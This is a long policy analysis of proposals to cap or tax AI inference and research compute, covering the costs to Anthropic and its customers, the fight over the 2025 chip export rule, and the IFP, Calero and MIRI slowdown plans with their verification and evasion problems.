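In the last row, the cap makes Anthropic richer in the same way a cartel makes money, because all the sellers restrict their output and the price goes up. Which row applies depends largely on which providers are capped. If only Anthropic were capped, its customers could switch to OpenAI or Google after a small price rise, so the elasticity would be high. If every provider were capped, customers would have no similar alternative, and the providers could all raise their prices together. An industry-wide cap could therefore hurt the companies less than the first estimate suggests, and hurt the people who use their models more.

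Besides using prices to drop the least valuable work, Anthropic could directly cut uses that bring in little money, such as free accounts, discounted overnight batch jobs and subscriptions with generous limits. Suppose, using invented shares, that these take 30% of Anthropic's serving compute and bring in 5% of its revenue. Anthropic could make the whole 20% cut there and lose only about 3% of its revenue, or $0.5 billion. It could also answer easy questions with a smaller model, or store answers that many customers ask for, so that customers would hardly notice part of the cut.

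This has limits. Companies already have a reason to cut wasteful work when chips are scarce and expensive, so the easy savings may be gone by the time a cap arrives. Some free users also become paying customers later. A use that brings in little money can still matter a great deal to the user, such as a student who can't afford a subscription.

### The compute shortage of 2026

Anthropic has already had fewer chips than it wanted, and in the third quarter of 2026 it made up part of the shortfall with $5.0 billion of short-term compute. It did not publish how much more this cost than compute under its multi-year contracts. If it paid 50% more, the same compute would have cost $3.3 billion under those contracts, and the extra $1.7 billion would be three times the quarter's operating loss.

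Revenue still rose by 47% in that quarter. The shortage reduced Anthropic's profit more visibly than its sales, because each dollar of serving compute brought in at least $5 of revenue. Anthropic could have paid double for those chips and still made money on them. Dina attributes the weaker margins to deals with smaller cloud providers such as Britain's Nscale, citing TechCrunch, which thought the dip was more likely temporary than lasting. Anthropic plans to replace the expensive capacity as its dedicated data centers open.

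Companies that are short of chips also ration them. Anthropic did this in August 2025, when it added weekly limits to its paid subscriptions. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, and gave the example of one user who had consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of output on a $200 plan. That supports the idea that a provider can cut a good deal of use and lose very little revenue. But these limits were mild, and a company would have to restrict many more people to cut its serving compute by a fifth.

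Sales figures can't show how large the gap between demand and supply was, because they leave out what customers would have bought if more had been available. The growth in existing customers' spending is one clue to its size. In September 2026, Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then. A supplier whose existing customers increase their spending at that rate will struggle to find enough chips even without new customers.

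A shortage shows roughly what customers would go through under a cap, but it is a poor guide to a cap's other effects. During a shortage, a company can get more chips by paying more, as Anthropic did. Under a legal cap, a company couldn't exceed its limit at any price unless the law let companies trade their allowances. A shortage also raises the price of chips, which gives chip makers and cloud companies an incentive to build more and so helps to end it. A cap on inference would weaken that incentive. Chips would stand idle or move to other work, rents would fall, and the firms that profited so much from the shortage would be among the main losers.

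A cap has one advantage over a shortage: a legislature can announce it in advance. With two years' notice, Anthropic could let short-term contracts lapse and sign fewer new ones, and its customers could prepare. But the shortage hit companies unevenly, so Anthropic's customers could move to a provider with spare capacity. An industry-wide cap would make that much harder.

### What users would lose beyond their bills

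Revenue measures what customers pay, but many would pay more if they had to. The difference between what a service is worth to customers and what they pay for it is called consumer surplus. Any surplus lost because of a cap would be part of the cap's cost, even though it doesn't appear in any company's accounts.

The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI gave American users about $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024. They asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up these tools for a month, and the average answer was $98. Multiplying that by twelve months and 82 million regular users gives the total. This method has the advantage of working for free services, which have no price to go by.

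Surveys of this kind can overestimate value, because people tend to ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. But the models and the number of users have grown enormously since 2024, so the estimate is too low for today. It also covers people's own use and leaves out the profits of businesses, which provide most of Anthropic's revenue. It does not subtract harm to others, such as schools that have to deal with essays written by AI.

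The survey asked about losing all use, which is the more serious problem for judging a cap. A cap that removed a random fifth of use would cost about a fifth of $97 billion, or $19 billion a year. But people would give up their least useful requests first, and those are worth far less than the average. The price calculation shows how much lower the loss could be. With an elasticity of 2, customers who drop out when the price rises by 10% valued what they gave up at 0% to 10% more than its old price, or 5% on average. On a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, that comes to only $0.16 billion. The remaining customers pay an extra $1.3 billion, which is a real loss to them but not to society as a whole, because Anthropic receives it.

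This small number depends on customers having time to adjust and on the highest bidders being the ones who need the service most, and neither is certain. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026, and about 250 of them spent over $10 million. Customers that spend this much have usually built their work around Claude. If a software company has organised its teams around Claude writing most of the code, losing access for a month may cost it many times its monthly Claude bill, because it can't hire and train programmers that quickly. The same company could adapt to a gradual price rise over two years with much less damage.

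Some customers could switch to open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can download and run on rented chips. If the cap covered only the leading developers, this would limit the harm to customers and move some of the inference to companies that the law doesn't cover.

### Freezing inference instead of cutting it

A freeze at today's level would not have to take anything from current customers on the first day, but the industry is growing so fast that it would soon amount to a cut. Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If that growth would otherwise have continued, a freeze would leave Anthropic after one year with 75% less compute than it would have had. New customers could get service only if existing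 customers used less or the models became more efficient.

Efficiency can make up for much of this. Kahn reports that Anthropic's cost of serving customers rose by 135% in a year while its revenue rose by 1,300%. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about $1.0 billion on serving and earned about $1.2 billion. A year later, it earned $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving. If a law had frozen the serving budget at its 2025 level and everything else had happened as it did, Anthropic would have earned about $6.9 billion in the first half of 2026. That is 57% less than it did earn, but six times as much as the year before.

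The comparison is rough. A law would probably freeze chip-hours rather than budgets, and a dollar bought more computing power in 2026 than in 2025. Scarcity would also have raised prices and so increased the revenue from the frozen budget. But the models of 2026 earned more partly because they were better, and a broad cap would have restricted some of the research that improved them. Still, the comparison shows that customers could keep getting more and better service for some time after a freeze.

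A freeze would disrupt Anthropic's contracts more than its customers. Anthropic's obligations for the next twelve months are 1.8 times its annualized third-quarter compute spending. If it could not increase inference, it would still have to pay for about $31 billion of additional capacity, which it could use for something else, most obviously training, or leave idle. A 20% cut that applied only to future contracts might cost Anthropic and its suppliers less than an immediate freeze.

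### Whether the cost is worth bearing

People who favour a cap accept that it would be expensive, but argue that a catastrophe caused by AI would be so much worse that even a small reduction in its probability is worth the money. US government agencies have a standard way to make such comparisons, which is to value each death that a safety rule is expected to prevent at roughly $13 million.

Suppose a broad cap costs American companies and customers $100 billion a year, which is more than seven times the revenue Anthropic would lose from a 20% cut. A catastrophe that killed all 340 million Americans would be a loss of about $4,400 trillion on the agencies' scale. The cap would be worth its cost if each year of it lowered the probability of that catastrophe by about 1 in 44,000. Many AI researchers put the total risk at several percent or more, so by their estimates the required reduction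 is very small. The calculation leaves out people in other countries and future generations, and counting them would make the required reduction even smaller.

Anthropic has given some support to the view that the danger is close. In the amended filing, it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, which would trigger additional internal safety rules. A warning in a share prospectus is partly a legal precaution, but Anthropic had a commercial reason to omit this one if it thought the possibility remote.

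The weak point of the argument is its assumption that a broad cap would lower the risk at all. A company could respond by serving fewer customers and using the chips for training, which would speed up the dangerous work. Research could also move to countries without a cap. Slower access to AI also has risks, since hospitals could get useful tools later and defenders could have fewer agents to find flaws in their software. If these effects are large enough, the cap does more harm than good as well as costing money, and placing a higher value on human life would not justify it.

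A cap on research compute alone would cost less. Each dollar of compute taken from Anthropic's customers costs more than $5 in sales, while a dollar taken from its research slows the research directly and costs no sales until later. A research cap should therefore reduce the risk more for the same money. The best argument for a broad cap is that customers' money pays for the research, so lower sales would eventually mean fewer chips for Anthropic's researchers too. A broad cap also means auditors don't have to decide which inference is research. Its supporters would need to show that these two advantages are worth several billion dollars a year in lost service from Anthropic alone.

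## How cloud and chip companies fought the 2025 chip limits

In January 2025 the US government set limits on how many AI chips most foreign countries could buy. It withdrew them four months later, two days before companies were due to start complying. Oracle, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all objected in public. An inference cap would threaten the same companies' sales, so they would probably fight it too. This prediction rests on one case, and the 2025 rule limited exports, whereas a domestic cap would limit how companies use chips they already have.

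### What the rule limited

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, had already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies were buying them through subsidiaries in other countries. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion rule, therefore required a licence to export such chips anywhere in the world. It exempted much of the trade that the bureau considered safe.

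Buyers in 18 allied countries and territories, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could still get most chips without a licence. China, Russia and others under US arms embargoes remained shut out. The remaining countries, including Switzerland, Poland, India and Saudi Arabia, each had a limit on chip purchases.

The bureau measured computing power in "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The law firm Perkins Coie equated the country ceiling of 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. At that conversion rate, the rule's main limits were as follows.

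| Limit | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| One country's licensed imports, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 |
| The same, if its government gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | up to about 100,000 |
| One buyer's small orders in a calendar year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| One approved local company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | about 40,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5.06 billion | about 320,000 |

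The bureau would normally approve licences until a country reached its ceiling, and refuse them after that. By Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI had 35 times as much computing power at the end of 2025 as a country like Poland could import under licence in three years.

Small orders needed no licence and did not count toward the ceiling. If thirty buyers in one country each took the full 1,700 chips, they would import as much in one year as the ceiling allowed in three years. To stop one company from posing as several buyers, the bureau applied the limit to the ultimate parent company and made each buyer certify how much it had already received.

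Large cloud companies could avoid most of the licensing by applying for "Universal Validated End User" status, which was open to companies that met strict security standards and were based in the US or an allied country. A company with this status could build data centers in countries with ceilings without a licence for each shipment. But it could keep no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the US and the allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the US.

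Because these limits were percentages, the largest companies could put the most chips abroad. A US cloud company with a million H100-equivalents could put 70,000 in Poland, more than all the buyers who needed a licence could import combined. A company with 50,000 could put only 3,500 there. Local companies could apply for a national version of the status, with the fixed allowances in the table. The bureau set those allowances to keep local companies' clusters about a year behind those needed to train the most advanced models.

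Even this rule, which the industry considered extreme, did not limit how much inference customers could run over the internet. A bank in Warsaw could still send unlimited requests to an American model running on chips in Ohio.

### The companies' arguments

Oracle, a cloud computing provider, made the largest claim about lost sales. Ten days before the rule's publication, its executive vice president, Glueck (2025), wrote in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* that the draft would shrink the global chip market for US firms by 80%. That is hard to believe, because the rule barely touched sales to American and allied buyers. An 80% loss would mean those buyers made up no more than a fifth of the market, yet Microsoft alone planned to spend more than $40 billion on AI infrastructure in the US that year.

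Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle lobbied against the rule before it came out, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia earned more abroad than in the US, Fortune also reported, so it had more reason to worry about foreign sales than a cloud company with most of its data centers at home. But the 17% of Nvidia's revenue that came from China was already subject to older controls, so the new ceilings did not put that revenue at risk.

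A limit can also reduce sales before anyone reaches it. Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, a blog post from February 2025, argues that customers need confidence that they can buy more computing power later. A Polish bank that expects its needs to grow tenfold might choose another supplier now, even if Poland has used only a tenth of its allowance. An inference cap set well above present use could deter customers in the same way.

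Microsoft cited a $700 million expansion of its data centers in Poland as an example. At roughly $35,000 per chip, even spending all of that money on chips would buy only 20,000, well under the country's ceiling. Microsoft also said that the solid majority of its computing power would stay in the US, so the 50% rule would not have constrained it. Its complaint was more about future growth than existing plans.

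The companies also complained about the administrative burden. The bureau estimated that the rule would lead to 800 additional filings and that an ordinary electronic filing takes about half an hour, which works out to about 400 hours for the whole industry. Glueck focused instead on the cost of upgrading data centers. He wrote that the special status would require them to meet FedRAMP High, a US government security standard for sensitive data, with annual outside audits and rules on staffing and access. Most commercial data centers did not meet that standard, and he argued that upgrading them would change the economics of building data centers around the world.

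Oracle was probably closer to the real cost, since a security upgrade can mean rebuilding parts of a data center and hiring staff. But a company could avoid the upgrade by not applying for the status and staying within the ordinary limits. An inference cap could create a similar gap between the official estimate and the true cost, because the form for reporting how many chip-hours went to research might take half an hour to fill in, but the system that measures them could take a year to build.

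Glueck argued that the rule would harm ordinary users, citing fraud detection at banks, AI features in business software, and better search results. Nvidia mentioned medicine, farming, manufacturing and education, and called the rule a "regulatory morass" that would restrict mainstream computing. In an earlier statement, quoted in HotHardware's *NVIDIA Is Furious Over Biden Admin's Sweeping Tech Export Restrictions*, the company objected to controls on "everyday" data center computers.

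The rule would have had little effect on most such users. A hospital that wanted its own chips could import up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, far more than most hospitals need, and it could use American models over the internet without limit. Nvidia also complained that the rule covered technology found in gaming PCs, but the bureau had widened an exception that let sellers export powerful chips to most of the world without a licence if the chips were not meant for data centers.

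Glueck dismissed the small-order exemption as "essentially a null set". The complaint is fair for a cloud company, which pools the demand of thousands of customers and would use up 1,700 chips quickly. It is much weaker for the customers themselves, although some of them would have needed a local cloud because the law required them to keep data in the country or because a distant data center responds too slowly.

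These companies all argued that the rule would help foreign rivals, usually Chinese ones. Glueck (2024), in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, had already predicted that the US would cede most of the world's advanced AI to China. Microsoft compared the danger to China's rapid rise in 5G mobile networks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in a television interview that the allies would need more chips, and that the US would lose the business and the relationships to other countries if it did not supply them, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia Urge Trump to Revise Chip Export Curbs* (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers, also warned of "ceding strategic markets".

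This was the most persuasive argument, but it depended on China having chips to sell abroad. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the bureau under President Trump, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most would go to customers in China. A country that reached its limit on American chips would have struggled, in the short run, to buy many more from Huawei.

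*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the risk that countries with ceilings could gradually move away from American technology and turn to open-weight models, which the rule left uncontrolled and Chinese companies offered freely. The cloud and chip companies' warning is more plausible over five or ten years than for 2025.

### Who gained from the exemptions

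Large American cloud companies gained more from the special status than their smaller competitors did. They could spread the cost of certification over many data centers, and the percentage limits gave them a bigger allowance. Glueck reported that officials presented the rule as protection for these companies against foreign competition. He replied that Oracle didn't "need a ride" and wanted the government out of the way.

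Unlike Oracle, Microsoft asked Trump to remove the limits on quantity but keep the security standards and the strict requirements for data center operators. It also asked for more resources for the Commerce Department to speed up approvals and strengthen enforcement. The quantity limits restricted Microsoft's growth, but it could meet the standards more easily than most companies. A company that can afford certification gains when its smaller rivals also have to get it, though Microsoft may also have believed that the standards were good for national security.

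The other exemptions helped a wider range of organizations. Chip makers could still sell to the allied markets almost without restriction. Universities and small firms could buy chips under the small-order limit. Factories that make or assemble the chips got their own exemption so the rule would not interrupt the supply chain. AI companies could keep selling to customers abroad from American data centers, and anyone could publish a model's weights without a licence.

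Anthropic supported the rule. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent two weeks before companies had to comply, asked the government to keep and strengthen the framework, calling it essential to competition with China. Anthropic sells the use of models rather than chips, so the limits threatened few of its own sales and would have slowed some of its possible rivals. The industry may not divide this way over an inference cap, which would restrict Anthropic directly.

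### From the withdrawal to November 2026

The bureau announced on May 13, 2025, that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Oracle and Microsoft had made the same points.

But the companies may have had less influence than this suggests. Trump took office a week after the rule appeared, and his administration was reversing many of Biden's policies. Foreign governments had also protested against the rule. On the day the administration announced the withdrawal, Trump began a visit to Saudi Arabia, and American companies announced large chip sales there that week. The withdrawal is good evidence that the government agreed with the companies, but weaker evidence that they persuaded it.

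In July 2025 Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to reinstate parts of the rule, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2025). A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allowed a company to sell certain chips to China if it shipped no more than 50% as many of each type there as it did to American customers. This still limits quantity, but the limit rises with American sales.

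The Commerce Department also drafted another worldwide licence requirement, but withdrew it in March 2026 without an explanation (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). Officials called the draft preliminary. By then, companies had spent nearly a year without knowing which parts of the Diffusion rule still applied, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had stopped enforcing it without repealing it. In May, the bureau explained in guidance that chips for companies headquartered in China had needed a licence all along, under older rules (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

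Microsoft's complaint had changed by July 2026. Its president, Brad Smith, told Nolan that everyone was reluctant to call for regulation, but that the US already had it, without transparent or complete rules (*Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, 2026). Microsoft might accept a clear limit more readily than an unclear one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, formally deletes the Diffusion rule, which the bureau says it never enforced. The new rule applies to foreign data centers that rent computing power to companies based in China and other embargoed countries. These companies had been able to use American chips over the internet without importing them. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the new rule the first policy response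 to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive.

A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data center that supplies these customers with more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100-equivalents. The law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that linked data centers count as one. A company therefore can't stay under the limit by splitting one large customer's computing power among several of them. The firm advises operators to consider keeping computing power for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

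After the ceilings had gone, the government still favoured American cloud companies and ordinary commercial uses. The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, which pick posts on social media or products in an online shop, for example, because they do not pose the same threat to national security. It also began requiring licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted shipments to American companies there if the sellers report them.

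### Why cloud companies have a stake in an inference cap

Amazon, Google and Microsoft earn money from AI companies by renting them chips, selling their models to other businesses, and owning shares in them. A broad cap would reduce each kind of income, but at different times.

An inference cap would first hurt cloud companies' resale of AI models. Many businesses buy Claude through a cloud marketplace, where it appears on the same bill as their storage and other software, and the cloud company keeps part of the price. By one estimate, more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through these marketplaces, which is at least $6.8 billion a quarter at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. If a cap cut these sales by a fifth, the loss would be about $1.4 billion a quarter. The cloud companies would lose their share of that, along with some of the other business that customers bring when they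 choose a cloud for its AI models.

The value of their shares would also fall quickly, since investors would expect slower growth. Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. A month later, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion, which gives Nvidia, the largest chip maker, a stake in how much its customers' models sell.

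Cloud companies' rental income would fall last, because Anthropic has made long-term commitments. It would fall when contracts ended or when an AI company could no longer pay. Cloud companies would then have to find other customers to rent the chips, and under an industry-wide cap many of them would be looking at the same time.

These interests can also conflict. If a cap covered only Anthropic, Google would lose rent, resale income and share value, but it could sell more of its Gemini models to Anthropic's customers. An industry-wide cap would restrict Gemini too, so Google could not offset its losses this way. Google might therefore prefer a rule that applied only to companies above a certain level of risk, as long as its own lab stayed below that level.

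Even a cap that exempted customers would probably meet some of this opposition, because it would reduce demand for chips. An AI company that had to move compute from research to customers could serve its growing business for some time without new chips. Customers would get more capacity and probably lower prices, but Nvidia would sell fewer chips and cloud companies would rent out fewer.

Cloud companies also have good access to the officials who might write a cap. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, an Amazon spokesperson told Reuters, in a report carried by Business Recorder, that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks. Amazon is Anthropic's supplier, reseller and shareholder, so its advice could be well informed and still reflect its interests. Officials would need another source of advice on what a cap would do.

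### Limits on exports and limits on use

Companies may resist a broad cap more strongly than they fought the 2025 limits. Most of the people who stood to lose under the Diffusion rule lived abroad and could not vote in American elections. A cap on use in the US would affect American businesses and voters, and cloud companies could ask their customers to complain to Congress. The rule also let companies keep serving foreign customers by running models in the US and sending the output abroad. A broad cap would restrict that service wherever the customer lived.

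In 2025 the companies warned that other countries would buy Chinese chips. Under a domestic cap, they could instead warn that American customers would switch to Chinese models, which they can do in an afternoon and without a new data center in the US. To prevent this, a cap could also cover foreign models that run on American chips, but it would do little to restrict models that run on chips in China.

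Other differences would make a cap easier to defend. Foreign governments helped defeat the Diffusion rule because it ranked their countries, which a domestic cap would not do. A research cap would also spare the hospitals and banks that the companies mentioned in their statements, so Microsoft or Oracle would find it harder to present a limit on Anthropic's research agents as a threat to ordinary business software.

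Under export control law, the bureau could issue the Diffusion rule without first publishing a proposal and waiting for comments, and a new administration could drop it just as easily. A lasting limit on domestic inference would probably need an act of Congress. Companies would have many more chances to weaken the act before it passed, but a later president could not repeal it without Congress.

An inference cap would be harder to enforce than an export limit. An export leaves a record when a chip crosses a border, but the same chip can answer a customer's question one second and run a research agent the next. The November 2026 rule partly addresses this by requiring companies to find out who uses rented chips and how much computing power each group of customers gets. But it groups customers by where they are headquartered, which is much easier to check than whether a piece of work improves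 an AI model.

The companies would probably ask for exemptions like those from 2025 and 2026. Cloud companies could propose a certified status for data centers that serve outside customers and point out that the AI developer doesn't control the chips there. Social media companies and online shops could copy the existing exemption for recommender systems. Small firms could ask for an allowance like the earlier one of 1,700 chips a year.

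The small-firm allowance would be the riskiest to copy unchanged. In 2025 the bureau considered 1,700 chips harmless because they were far too few to train a leading model, but they are enough to run many copies of an existing one. Thirty companies with separate owners could each stay within the allowance and together run research agents on 51,000 chips. An inference cap would have to add up the chips of all companies working on the same research, even if they have different owners.

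## Three proposals for customer use: exempt it, tax it or monitor it

Three proposals from people who want a slowdown to be possible would all let the public keep using today's AI models, and none limits total inference. They differ most in what customers could expect later. Customers would probably get more computing power and somewhat slower progress under the mildest plan, but might have to make do with today's models for decades under the strictest.

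Current law already leaves customer use mostly alone. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing rules based on computing power and finds that they all set duties by the compute used to train a model, not the compute used to run it.

### IFP's trigger

IFP would leave companies alone until their automated research became measurably dangerous. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. IFP does not propose the actual thresholds, but its illustrations include an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a widely used encryption method, one that designs a biological weapon cheap enough to make with ordinary commercial equipment, and models that improve faster than a set rate.

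If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff from the dangerous research to serving customers, building new applications, making models safer, or strengthening society's defences against AI. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, to write guidelines for such a move, including plans to keep the companies commercially viable. IFP also wants CAISI to sign contracts with AI companies, and mentions compute subsidies for their safety teams. Taxpayers and shareholders would then share the cost.

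The incentives might have to be large. Anthropic earned more than $5 for each dollar of compute it used to serve customers in the first half of 2026, but it used most of its compute for research. Either it valued the research more highly, or it expected extra customers to pay much less than the average.

IFP counts wider use as a benefit for several reasons. It sees great value in spreading the abilities models already have. It also worries that a company whose internal models are far ahead of the public ones could gain too much power, and selling access to better models would narrow that gap. And if the government has no careful plan when a crisis comes, voters may demand a crude one, such as a ban on data centers.

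Wider use is a poor remedy when the model itself is dangerous. If a model can break common encryption, giving customers more access to it increases the danger, and the freed compute should go to defence instead. The trigger is also weak, because crossing a threshold would only lead officials to consider moving resources. IFP doesn't ask anyone to commit to the guidelines in advance either, so officials could easily adopt the plan and then ignore it.

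### Calero's research cap and deployment tax

Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (June 2026) proposes a cap on the total compute a company may use for research in a year. Below the cap, the company would pay a tax that rises with the amount it uses, with a threshold high enough to exempt small firms. A separate cap on single training runs would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one giant model. Regulators could raise a company's research cap if it showed it could handle faster progress safely.

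Suppose a company has a cap of 40 units of research compute, and the tax on each unit rises evenly from zero at 10 units to 100% of the unit's price at 40. If the company used all 40 units, its tax would equal the price of 15 units.

None of this falls on customers, but Calero also proposes a second tax, on the use of AI models, to deal with mass unemployment. Job losses depend on how widely businesses use AI as well as on how good it is, so a limit on research would not control them directly. He suspects that weaker models mostly help workers while stronger ones replace them, so he would tax the most capable models most heavily. If job losses turned out to depend on the total amount of use instead, he would tax all use at the same rate, and if there were none, he would not tax use at all. The tax would raise revenue just as governments were collecting less from taxes on wages.

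Calero calls this part of his plan tentative, because no one has a good measure of which model is most capable. He doesn't rely on it to guard against catastrophic risks, which he thinks come from more capable models rather than from wider use.

He prefers gradual limits to a pause because he thinks preparation is most useful shortly before a dangerous capability arrives, when researchers can run experiments on models close to the ones they fear and get more help from AI. Suppose the danger is three years away. A six-month pause today would delay it but would not lengthen the final year, when preparation is most useful. Halving the speed of progress during that final year would make it last two years.

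A short pause could even make the last year shorter. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, so companies could catch up quickly once it ended. Calero calls this stored-up progress an overhang. It also builds under a slowdown, but more slowly, because companies can use some of the improvements as they go.

This argument's weakness is that nobody knows when the useful period begins. Calero admits this, and also that staying close to a dangerous capability for a long time gives thieves more time to steal a model. He would consider a full pause if the harm could come suddenly and without warning signs, or if society needed more time than a slowdown could give. He suggests limits that tighten automatically, because officials might be too slow to adjust them if AI research sped up sharply.

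### The MIRI draft

The strictest plan is the halt to superintelligence proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts it as a treaty led by the US and China. The draft restricts new training runs, further training of existing models and the ownership of linked chips. The last column gives the time that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take to reach each training limit.

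| Activity | Limit | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | above 10²² operations | US and Chinese inspectors must approve | about a week |
| Further training of an existing model | above 10²³ operations | banned | about 10 weeks |
| Training a new model | above 10²⁴ operations | banned, with possible exceptions | 2 years |
| Owning linked chips | above 16 H100-equivalents | declared and monitored site | – |
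| Running an existing model | none | allowed if inspectors can verify the chips' use | – |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Smaller groups of chips could stay where they are. Owners of larger groups would keep their chips, but those with fewer than 1,000 would have to move them to a shared site and use them remotely.

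Scher and colleagues name existing versions of ChatGPT as a legitimate use of the chips. The draft treaty sets no limit on how many people may use such a service. A company could also keep running a model that took more than 10²⁴ operations to train, as long as training finished before the treaty took effect.

Under this permission, the owner must switch off a site's chips if inspectors can't verify how the site is using them. Verification matters because a company with as much computing power as Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could in principle complete a banned training run in about 14 minutes. Chips that can reliably report their own use may take two to five more years to develop, so inspectors would at first have to be on site all the time. The drafters expect the largest data centers to keep serving customers while inspectors install their equipment.

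Customer use could continue under the treaty, but it might not grow much. The treaty's governing council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The draft also bans research into faster or more efficient AI chips, and its commentary extends the research restrictions to better algorithms for running models. The price of using AI has fallen mainly because of such improvements, so it might stop falling.

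AI companies would bear most of the cost, because they could no longer sell better models each year. Under such a freeze, Anthropic might be unable to pay for the computing power it has reserved. The governments on the council would fund the inspections. They might also buy chips from owners who want to sell, or subsidise electricity for owners who move their chips.

### A consumer, a hospital and a software company

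Chatbot subscribers would probably gain from IFP's plan. AI companies would need customers for the freed chips, so they might cut prices or raise usage limits, though the next model would take longer to arrive. Calero's research cap would have a similar effect, but if his deployment tax took effect, the best models would cost more. Subscribers could avoid most of the tax by choosing an older model. Under the MIRI draft, chatbots would stay about as good as they are now, and could become more expensive if demand grew faster than the supply of chips.

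A hospital might use a general model to write patient notes and a specialised one to read scans. IFP would welcome more computing power for both. Calero's deployment tax would probably apply to the general model but not the specialised one. The general model would be taxed even if it saved nurses' time without replacing anyone, because the rate depends on what a model can do rather than on what happens to jobs. The MIRI draft encourages medical research and lets officials exempt medical models from the training limits. But a hospital that used more than 10²² operations to train a model would have to give inspectors supervised access to the training data, which could include patient records.

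A software company whose agents write most of its code would have the most to lose under Calero's tax, since it uses the most capable models heavily and may well be replacing programmers. If it spends $1 million a year on such a model, a 30% tax passed on in full would add $300,000. If an open-weight model could do the same work for $1.1 million, the company would switch as soon as the tax exceeded 10%. Calero concedes that open-weight models limit how high the tax can go.

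Under the MIRI draft, the same company could keep its agents and adapt them with modest further training. Its rivals would face the same freeze, so it would not fall behind them. But if its product made AI training cheaper, the company might have to stop selling it. IFP's plan would give the company more agents for its money, and the company itself would be unlikely to cross any of the thresholds.

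### What a firm would gain by relabelling its work

Under IFP's plan, an AI company could collect the incentives and continue its research by calling it product development. The label might be partly true, because customers want better coding agents, and a better coding agent is also a better AI researcher. A company close to a threshold would also gain by understating its rate of progress.

Under Calero's plan, the imaginary company at its cap of 40 units would pay a 100% tax on the last unit. If it passed that unit off as customer inference, it would avoid the tax and make room for another unit of research. The deployment tax, if it were in force, would offset some of this gain, because research agents usually run on a company's best models, which are taxed at the highest rate.

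Calero would count any compute as research if the company controls it and the company's research benefits from the results. As a rough check, auditors could subtract customer inference from all the compute the company owns. That works only if the company reports customer inference honestly, so auditors would also need to compare the reported figure with what customers paid for. A company could also split itself in two to get a second allowance, so regulators would have to treat the parts as one company. The cap on single training runs is Calero's backstop, since a very large training run is hard to pass off as anything else.

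The MIRI draft doesn't limit inference, so a company would gain by disguising training as inference, but not by passing off one kind of inference as another. Inspectors could prevent this disguise by requiring slow connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than inference does.

Slow connections would not stop a company from using an existing model as a research agent. The draft relies on its ban on the research itself to prevent that. Scher and colleagues admit that checking whether someone is training a new AI is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing forbidden work. Similarly, the power meters that IFP suggests might distinguish training from inference, but a customer's coding agent and a company's research agent could draw power in much the same way.

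### The case for exemptions, and the reply

People who depend on AI would notice a cut in service immediately, but nobody would see the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, therefore wants restraints to allow continued use of existing models, which would reduce both the economic losses and the political opposition. Barnett also co-wrote the MIRI draft, whose drafters considered switching off all AI chips but decided that the extra safety was not clearly worth the loss. They expect superintelligence to end in catastrophe, so their choice suggests how much they think public support matters.

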